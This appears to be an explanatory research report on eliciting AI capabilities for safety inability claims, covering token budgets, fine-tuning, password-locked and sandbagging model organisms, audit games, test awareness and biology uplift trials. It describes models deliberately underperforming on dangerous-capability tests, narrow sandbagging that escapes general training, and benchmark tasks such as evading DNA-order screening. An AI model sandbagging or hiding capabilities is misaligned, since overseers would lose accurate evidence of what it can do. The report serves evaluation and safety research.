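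METR sets token and time limits and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. But it considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can provide little evidence about how a very large budget affects performance on projects that take people weeks.

METR and Epoch AI developed a benchmark for this purpose. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

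Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which an agent has to write new versions of 25 programs that produce exactly the same output as the originals. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see the source code or use the internet. According to Epoch AI, the agent can check its work on some of the tests at any time. The benchmark hides an average of 34% of the tests, so the agent can't pass just by copying the expected outputs into a table.

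Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, just short of the strict standard for solving the task. One run on another of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped Opus 4.7 at about 4% of what it spent on the bioinformatics program. A failure under that limit would have been very weak evidence that the model couldn't do weeks of programming work.

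MirrorCode is less useful for measuring how performance changes with the budget, because the two versions with different budgets also use different sets of tasks. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while most tasks in the original study allowed 1 billion. The models have also probably seen some of the original programs in training. But they rebuilt several programs that Epoch AI's check suggested they hadn't memorised and failed on some they apparently had, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

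### One long run or several shorter ones

A developer with 100 million tokens to use still has to decide how to divide them. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents worked on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a solution can always be improved.

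Scores on such problems are hard to compare, so the team used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of producing the better solution. Suppose one person makes ten independent attempts at a problem and another makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with odds of 10 to 1. In general, if one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m*, the difference is:

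Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(*n* / *m*)

Restarting from scratch therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. An agent that gains more than that by continuing is building on its earlier work. If it gains less, the tokens would be more useful in a fresh attempt.

Several agents beat this standard at first. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but by the largest budgets their overall rate of improvement had fallen below the standard. On one packing puzzle, splitting the 100 million tokens across three runs gave a rating 264 points higher than a single long run and 355 points higher than ten short ones. A 264-point lead means the three runs together would find a better solution than the single long run about 82% of the time.

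McFadyen and colleagues found smaller differences on software and maths tasks. Dividing the token budget among ten runs raised the average share of tasks solved from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, and from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less, and Opus 4.6 did worse on both benchmarks with ten runs than with one. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the tokens may therefore underestimate some models.

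More tokens did not let the agents keep up with the best people over several days. Liu and colleagues found that in a past programming contest, the agents' progress levelled off within a day, while the ten strongest human competitors kept improving and eventually overtook them. This gives some support to the claim that those agents could not match experts on long projects, because they fell behind even with a large budget. But Epoch AI was testing newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 2026, and a model that learns more from its earlier work might not level off so soon.

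## What does fine-tuning reveal, and can it undo deliberate underperformance?

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets don't change a model's weights, so they may do little to improve the results of a model that has learned to deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Clymer and colleagues' inability argument relies on it to reveal what the model can do.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

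Testers can fine-tune a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model tasks with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone who can do the task well, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise good attempts. However, the model has to succeed occasionally for reinforcement learning to have any good attempts to strengthen.

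Both methods can teach a skill as well as reveal one. A pianist who gave up ten years ago might relearn an old sonata with a few hours of practice, while a beginner would need years. Similarly, if five examples raise a model's score from 20% to 80%, the model probably had most of the skill already. If the same gain took 100,000 examples, the training may have taught the skill.

Even when a model is fine-tuned on only a few examples, a high score afterward doesn't always show that it already had the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then scored close to 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

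If anyone can download a model's weights, a skill counts against the inability claim even if fine-tuning taught it, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too. The model's score after fine-tuning may overstate what users could get from it if they can't fine-tune it themselves.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It could not withdraw them afterwards, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

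They used reinforcement learning in both domains. One stage rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero. For biology, the model trained with web browsing and on expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cyber, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and web access.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both domains. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

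| Test | Comparison | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts. The released model scored about 0% because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology | 80th-percentile expert: 63%. Experts' most common answers: 80% | Between the two, and about level with o3 |
| Errors in published protocols | Median expert: 42% | Below the median expert and o3 |
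| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | Below that expert and o3 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | o3 | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated network attacks | o3: none completed without hints | None completed without hints |

Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially. In cyber, it raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points.

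They attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and improving web browsing. On the cyber tasks, the original model had no refusals to remove, and browsing didn't help much. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

The same method therefore uncovered a large elicitation gap in biology and a small one in cyber. A tester who left the refusals in place could have made a false claim about the model's biological knowledge without affecting the cyber result. At least for this model, refusals were a weak common cause of failure in the two domains.

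After cyber training, gpt-oss still wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. METR had judged similar failures in GPT-4o to be fixable. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that the failures persisted in gpt-oss, because it had already been trained extensively as an agent. But their scaffolds were basic, so the failures could reflect either a real limit of the model or under-elicitation that reinforcement learning did not correct.

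They also acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

OpenAI did not attempt the same training for AI research. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area, and that the elicitation gap was probably small because the model's original training already included many software and research problems. That is plausible, but they did not measure the gap for autonomy.

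### Models with a known hidden skill

When an ordinary model fails after fine-tuning, testers can't check whether it had the skill. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden skill that they know how to switch on.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

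A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and maths problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed well below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets harder as models improve, because once a model is better than every available expert, none of them can provide demonstrations at its level.

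Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it worked only when the locked model sometimes got the answer right. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64. If only one solution in 1,000 were correct, a round would have a 47% chance of producing any correct solution, and almost everything the model trained on would be wrong. Something like this happened on the maths problems, where the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely found good solutions.

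Password-locking may also be easier to undo than a habit that forms naturally. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired it later through fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the similar objection that success against an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak.

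Hofstätter and colleagues built password-locked and "circuit-broken" test models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Training had disrupted the circuit-broken models' internal processing on the relevant prompts. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues retested a base model and a chat-trained model of each kind in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

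Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the two password-locked models, with average scores of 28% and 18%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. Fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken base model, with 58% compared to 27% for the worked examples. Neither method did well on the circuit-broken chat model.

These results are much less encouraging for fine-tuning than Greenblatt and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues trained on a small number of multiple-choice questions, the format that had needed hundreds of examples. Their results also varied widely between training runs. The password-locked base model averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a tester who trained it only once could easily have got a misleading result.

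Training only selected attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words, worked better. The selected heads were those whose connections to related heads weakened most when the model underperformed. Training them raised the scores of both password-locked models to about 52%.

### The sandbagging audit

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, made the problem more realistic by having one team hide the skills and another look for them. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a trigger was present. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

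Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar deliberately underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The three harmless models had odd behaviors or unexpectedly weak skills that could make them look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly and thought Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, including Cedar.

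The most effective method was training a model on one correct answer to a question from the test itself. On every test, this raised Cedar's score above its score with the trigger. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later check showed that it would have added about 35 points.

Oak's trigger restored only 13 points of hidden performance, while training added almost three times as much, so some of the gain must have been ordinary improvement. One harmless model also gained 10 points on science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. For an inability claim, though, the developer mainly needs to know how high the score goes, whatever the cause.

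Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden performance, because Cedar and Oak were not refusing the tasks but attempting them and getting them wrong. This is a problem for developers who rely on one helpful-only model across several domains, since training for compliance alone might not raise a sandbagging model's scores.

Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the audit used only one blue team. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which sandbag because of their own goals might be harder to elicit than these.

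### Can training in one domain restore another?

The experiments suggest that if a model underperforms in three domains for the same reason, training it in one can fix all three, depending on where the model was holding back. This would be especially useful in biology, where good training examples can themselves be dangerous.

| Experiment | Where the model underperformed | Where the training examples came from | Effect on other tasks |
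|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Programming and maths | One of the two | Largely restored both |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Some domains | A domain left out of the locking | Worked poorly |
| Taylor and colleagues, Cedar | Many tasks | One other task | Large gains, except after training on tic-tac-toe |
| Taylor and colleagues, Oak | Hacking exercises only | Other tasks | Did not reveal the sandbagging |
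| Niyigaba and colleagues | Everywhere, on instruction | General-knowledge questions | Raised scores on questions about dangerous knowledge |

In the last experiment, the models were prompted to underperform. Training on general-knowledge questions raised Mistral-24B's score on a test of weapons-related and cyber knowledge from 25% to 59%, and Qwen3-32B's from 30% to 55%. The training data included no questions from that test.

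Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one locked subject could even unlock subjects with different passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with. They suggest that the model may represent correctness in a general way rather than separately for each subject. If so, training that restores correct answers in one locked subject will tend to restore them in the others.

Oak is the important exception for dangerous capabilities. It performed normally on the other tasks, so training on them created no pressure to change its behavior on hacking tasks.

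### Underperformance confined to dangerous tasks

Joshua Clymer's post for Redwood Research explains this difference by how widely a model underperforms. He calls underperformance unconcentrated if a model that underperforms on the test would probably also do so during general training. For example, if a model is averse to harmful tasks and the developer includes some of them when training it to be helpful, the aversion will show up there and the training can remove it. Concentrated underperformance is limited to a few tasks, perhaps the most dangerous ones, so it may never appear during general training.

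Cedar and Oak fit this account fairly well, since training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak, which sandbagged narrowly. However, broad sandbagging doesn't guarantee that training on other tasks will help. Training against refusals had no effect on Cedar, presumably because that training rewarded compliance and Cedar was already complying. This is consistent with Clymer's argument, which also requires the training to penalise poor performance.

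Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks is the obvious way to address concentrated underperformance, but a developer may have few such tasks. Clymer describes a hypothetical developer with ten tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

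Fine-tuning on human demonstrations might also make a model do worse than it would by its own methods, because people and AI agents can work differently. On METR's research engineering tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own approach, but a sandbagging model might avoid approaches that work. Clymer thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which approach to try.

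He also argues that sandbagging is hard to do well. A model that holds back on a few tasks will have an oddly uneven set of skills, which testers may notice. One that holds back on many tasks gives ordinary training more chances to correct it. Testers are least likely to notice sandbagging on skills that nobody knows how to predict, because a low score there won't look strange.

### Why all three claims could fail

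Oak underperformed in only one subject, so its behaviour would make only a cyber inability claim false. Another model could hold back on anything that looked like a test of dangerous capability. Designing a pathogen and breaking into a server require different knowledge, but tests of either would trigger the same behaviour. Using separate tasks, tools and graders in each domain would give little protection against this.

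In the earlier worked example, this would resemble a rare error that overturns most claims, but not necessarily all of them, because a model can hide only the skills it has. A model with strong hacking skills but little practical knowledge of virology might sandbag in both domains, and the biological inability claim would still be true.

The autonomy claim is probably less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance where it concerns AI research. Developers train models intensively on programming and research, and their staff use them for both every day. Clymer notes that a model that held back on research in general would be working against the many engineers trying to improve its research ability. But few employees have any reason to ask a model for help with a biological weapon, so hidden skill there could go unnoticed for longer.

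A model can underperform in this way without planning to. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could cause it by accident, for example by training a model to stop refusing openly while it still tends to avoid harmful tasks. The model might then learn to give poor answers instead of refusing. If the developers used this helpful-only model in biology, cyber and autonomy tests, their attempt to improve elicitation would have introduced the same error into all three.

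Fine-tuning in one domain could help test an inability claim in another. If the same habit of holding back lowers scores in every dangerous domain, fine-tuning on hacking exercises might also raise the biology score. A large rise after training that contained no biology would be a reason to doubt the claim that the model lacks biology capability, but the absence of a rise would prove little. None of these experiments tested this idea on a model that had learned to hold back on its own.

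### Evidence from released models

The evidence that released models notice tests is much stronger than the evidence that they deliberately fail them. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models underperformed without being explicitly told to, but the researchers had designed the situation to test whether this could happen. In late 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged, but noted growing doubts about how long it would keep working.

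To check Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, Anthropic researchers read the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model did not mention in its reasoning. Anthropic's later monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also found no explicit sandbagging.

How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of whether it has noticed the test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 was better at telling tests from real use when asked.

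A model that notices it is being tested won't necessarily score lower, and might even try harder. When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse. That experiment measured what the model was willing to do. Repeating it on biology, cyber and autonomy tests would help show whether awareness also affects the model's apparent capabilities, and whether it lowers scores in all three domains at once.

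## Do the gains seen in cyber and autonomy tests carry over to biology?

The largest gains so far came from tasks that a computer can score, such as capture-the-flag challenges or speeding up a program. Computers can also score some biology tests, but others depend on people who ask the model for help and then follow its instructions in a laboratory.

Developers and outside groups test claims of biological inability in four main ways. They ask the model knowledge questions, give it agent tasks that involve biological software, have experts red-team it, and run trials in which novices attempt biological work with its help.

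The knowledge questions now provide little support for an inability claim. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Better elicitation could only raise these scores, so the remaining inability claims in biology must rely mainly on the other kinds of test.

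In a trial with novices, the participants do the eliciting, so poor results are weak evidence about what the model can do. Whether the participants' lack of skill counts as under-elicitation depends on the claim. A claim about lone amateurs should allow for the mistakes that amateurs make. But if the claim also covers a group that has practised with chatbots for a year, the participants' lack of skill and training is part of the elicitation gap.

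### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked.

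The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed.

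Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates than they saw, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 skilled forecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the survey predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. This chance is comparable to *e*, the probability that a test reveals a capability that exists. Someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely before the trial should still think it about 40% likely after the trial.

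The less demanding measures look better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so the estimate is more a reason to run a bigger trial than a finding to rely on.

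Participants may also have got less out of the models than more skilled users would have. They had four hours of training in using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allowed for a single attempt at a hacking exercise. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because an agent's count includes a lot of program output, but the difference is still large.

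People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. Alternatively, people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since it might not hold for models with better software around them or for more proficient users.

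### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Some readers took the trial as confirmation that novices are stopped by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their team, from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable way to join them before doing any bench work. These choices take no manual skill, and the team expected that a model with enough context would get them right.

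The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the right product, which suggested that most people failed at the bench. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of them also used a method that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

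If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and then done as well at the bench as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, a good part of what looked like a lack of manual skill came from wrong advice that nobody caught.

It's harder to tell how much of the wrong advice was due to under-elicitation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do, and also made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If a better prompt would have produced the right answer, the model had the capability and the participant failed to elicit it. Training participants would not have prevented the other errors, and the trial's completion rates reflect both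 kinds.

Either way, a developer can't use a trial of mid-2025 models to support an inability claim about a model from late 2026, especially when the newer models no longer give some of the advice that held participants back.

### Novices with models, and models without novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with no laboratory work. They had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little over threefold.

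Models did not help novices on every task. On a long virology design task, novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without them. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add.

Models working alone often beat novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, which covers practical research questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. On the first test, a tester who relied on the novices' scores would have recorded about half the performance the model achieved alone.

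This is one of the clearer signs of an elicitation gap in biology, but the participants could switch between several models, so it isn't a clean comparison of one model in two set-ups. The participants may also have trusted the models too little. Most tried to verify what the models told them, but Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the models was associated with better scores.

Novices outscored the best model alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 0.278 to 0.211. This exception is weak evidence because the team stopped collecting data on the exam early, after a few participants found some of its questions online.

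Earlier trials were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues mention samples of 8 to 10 people, and Hong and colleagues found that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had no more than ten participants or were short. Zhang and colleagues also describe trials by Anthropic in 2025, in which models gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons. Those results contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

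The trials therefore found that models clearly helped with computer work, but found no clear effect on whether participants completed the whole sequence of laboratory work. Laboratory work still requires a person or a robot, but an attacker can let the model do the computer work alone, so a trial with novices may badly understate the danger from that part.

### Agents, robots and error messages

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three biological tasks. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that fit together, write a program for a laboratory robot, and disguise DNA sequences from the screening that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They could use a command line, Python and, for two of the tasks, web search. Experts spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI, and their average scores were 0.33, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively.

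Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got one on the robot program. The models did worst at evading the screening, a task with no published method.

Refusals complicate the results. Opus 4.6 refused none of the robot tasks, more than half of the DNA design tasks and all of the screening tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues corrected the scores for refusals, but no correction can produce a score for tasks the model always refused. For this one model in one scaffold, the part of the elicitation gap due to refusals varied by task even within biology.

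The robot task was also close to a scaffold experiment. A person gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a DNA assembly kit and photographs of a real robot. The model wrote a program, and the person tried to load it. If this produced an error, the person pasted the message back to the model, which consistently fixed the error on the next try. All three experiments produced the right DNA.

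The same model had done less well in the simulated version, even though it could check its programs in a simulator. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues suspect that it didn't always use the simulator thoroughly, whereas the person kept trying each program until it loaded without errors. Three experiments are very few, and the real set-up also used a different robot and gave the model different information. But if their explanation is right, the failures resembled METR's spurious ones, where an agent stopped before checking its work, and a scaffold that forced a check would help with robots as well as with software. This is the best hint so far that biology tests share an elicitation gap with cyber and autonomy tests.

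There is less evidence on inference-time compute. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison in which a molecular biologist graded models' reports on how a chemical treatment breaks open human cells. The open model Kimi K3 earned 75% at its high effort setting and 85% at its maximum, but one question and one grader aren't enough to tell whether extra effort helps in general. When Anthropic let two of its models use their thinking and effort settings on the image-based virology test, one score rose slightly and the other fell by about the same amount. Longer runs also brought no gain on the medical conversations in HealthBench.

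Fine-tuning raised biology scores in OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, mostly by removing refusals and improving web browsing. Refusals and weak browsing are different elicitation problems from an agent's failure to debug its code.

### Slow feedback

Programs are quick to check. "The code is there and it works or it doesn't," the head of the protein-design company Cradle said in R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom*. Biology has fewer quick checks. In Active Site's trial, participants who wanted to check whether they had assembled the right DNA sent off a sample and waited up to a day for the sequence. At one result per session, nobody could have done this more than about 40 times in eight weeks. By comparison, the company Irregular allowed agents 1,000 turns in a single attempt at a hacking exercise.

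Repeated attempts and large token budgets should therefore help less in the laboratory. A model can quickly write 50 versions of a protocol, but a novice still has to choose one, buy the materials and wait for the results.

Computer work in biology can have the same problem. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents rebuilt or repaired scientific programs. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. One project avoided this problem because it copied an existing program that maps genetic sequences, so the team could run both versions on the same data. The two versions agreed more than 99.8% of the time. An agent working on a new method has no older program to compare with.

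The gains from better scaffolds are therefore likely to carry over unevenly within biology. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can re-create specialised biological AI models from limited published information. This is largely a programming task, so improvements that help coding agents should mostly help here too. By contrast, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. In everyday work, such data can include conflicting observations and ambiguous images, and running code won't settle what an ambiguous image shows.

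Physical skill is the other difference, and people disagree about how much protection it gives. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the organisers expected to be hard for beginners. However, few participants in either group completed all three core tasks.

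Automation may weaken both obstacles. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. A person using such a laboratory would need less skill, and the agents could see results without waiting for someone to describe them. People still set up the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some of the equipment failures. Turner notes that the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and did not show that novices could do dangerous work there. They do show how an inability claim in biology could become more exposed to the gains seen in cyber. An agent that gets results from a robot overnight can practically retry an experiment, though still far more slowly than it could rerun a program.

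### Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others

All this suggests that biology has its own elicitation gap. But a model's scores on very different tests tend to rise together, and this well-known finding seems to be evidence against that.

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

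Researchers often explain this with a general factor, a single underlying ability that contributes to every score, as psychologists do for human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such factors with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. It found one large component and a second, named after Claude models, that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second component separated models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and perhaps mathematics.

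*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used the pattern to predict a model's score on a new task. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the method reduces the standard benchmark scores of 77 models to three components, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the new score from them. The predictions were more accurate than those based on model size and training compute, and they extended to complex tasks outside the original benchmarks.

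The number of factors is unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones inflates the correlations.

### Why correlated scores don't imply correlated gaps

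A correlation between biology and cyber scores across models does not show that the elicitation gaps are also correlated, because an elicitation gap is how much the same model's score improves in a better set-up.

Height and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. If a child stands on a box while being measured, she will appear taller, but her reading score won't change. The correlation across children therefore can't be used to predict how the box will affect her reading score.

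A correlation between models' cyber and biology scores doesn't show whether under-elicitation affects both domains or only cyber. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in cyber and the same in biology, a perfect correlation. If a better scaffold adds 20 points to every cyber score and nothing to biology, the correlation is still perfect, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the order nor the spacing. It would also be perfect if the scaffold added 20 points in both domains.

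Gaps usually vary from model to model, which makes the problem a little more complicated. Let *C* be a model's full capability in a domain and *G* its elicitation gap, so that its measured score is *C* − *G*. The covariance between two domains' measured scores, which is the part of a correlation that shows whether they rise together, is then:

Cov(*C*₁, *C*₂) − Cov(*C*₁, *G*₂) − Cov(*G*₁, *C*₂) + Cov(*G*₁, *G*₂)

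Only the last term measures whether the gaps rise together, but published correlations reflect all four. If the models range from early chatbots to the latest agents, they will probably differ so much in capability that the first term is far larger than the others.

To measure the last term, researchers would need to test the same models in both biology and cyber, with a plain set-up and a better one, and check whether the models that gain most in one domain also gain most in the other. This comparison would miss a gap that is the same size in every model, so they would also need to report the average gains.

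A general factor is still useful for checking an inability claim, because it lets scores in other domains predict a model's biology score. If a model does extremely well at cyber and software tasks but scores far below that prediction in biology, the developer should check for refusals or a poor scaffold before concluding that the model is weak at biology. Comparing scores won't reveal the problem if the model was similarly under-elicited on the cyber and software tests, since its biology score would then match the prediction.

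### What the comparisons cover

The few comparisons that applied the same method to the same models in several fields don't show equal gains, but they don't rule out a shared elicitation gap. The gpt-oss fine-tuning experiments covered only one model, and the experiments with larger token budgets didn't directly test dangerous biology.

The table summarizes the results for each elicitation method. "Gain" means that researchers measured an improvement, and "possible gain" means that something else also changed or that the evidence is very thin. "Not tested" means that none of the studies discussed tested the method, though a developer may have done so elsewhere.

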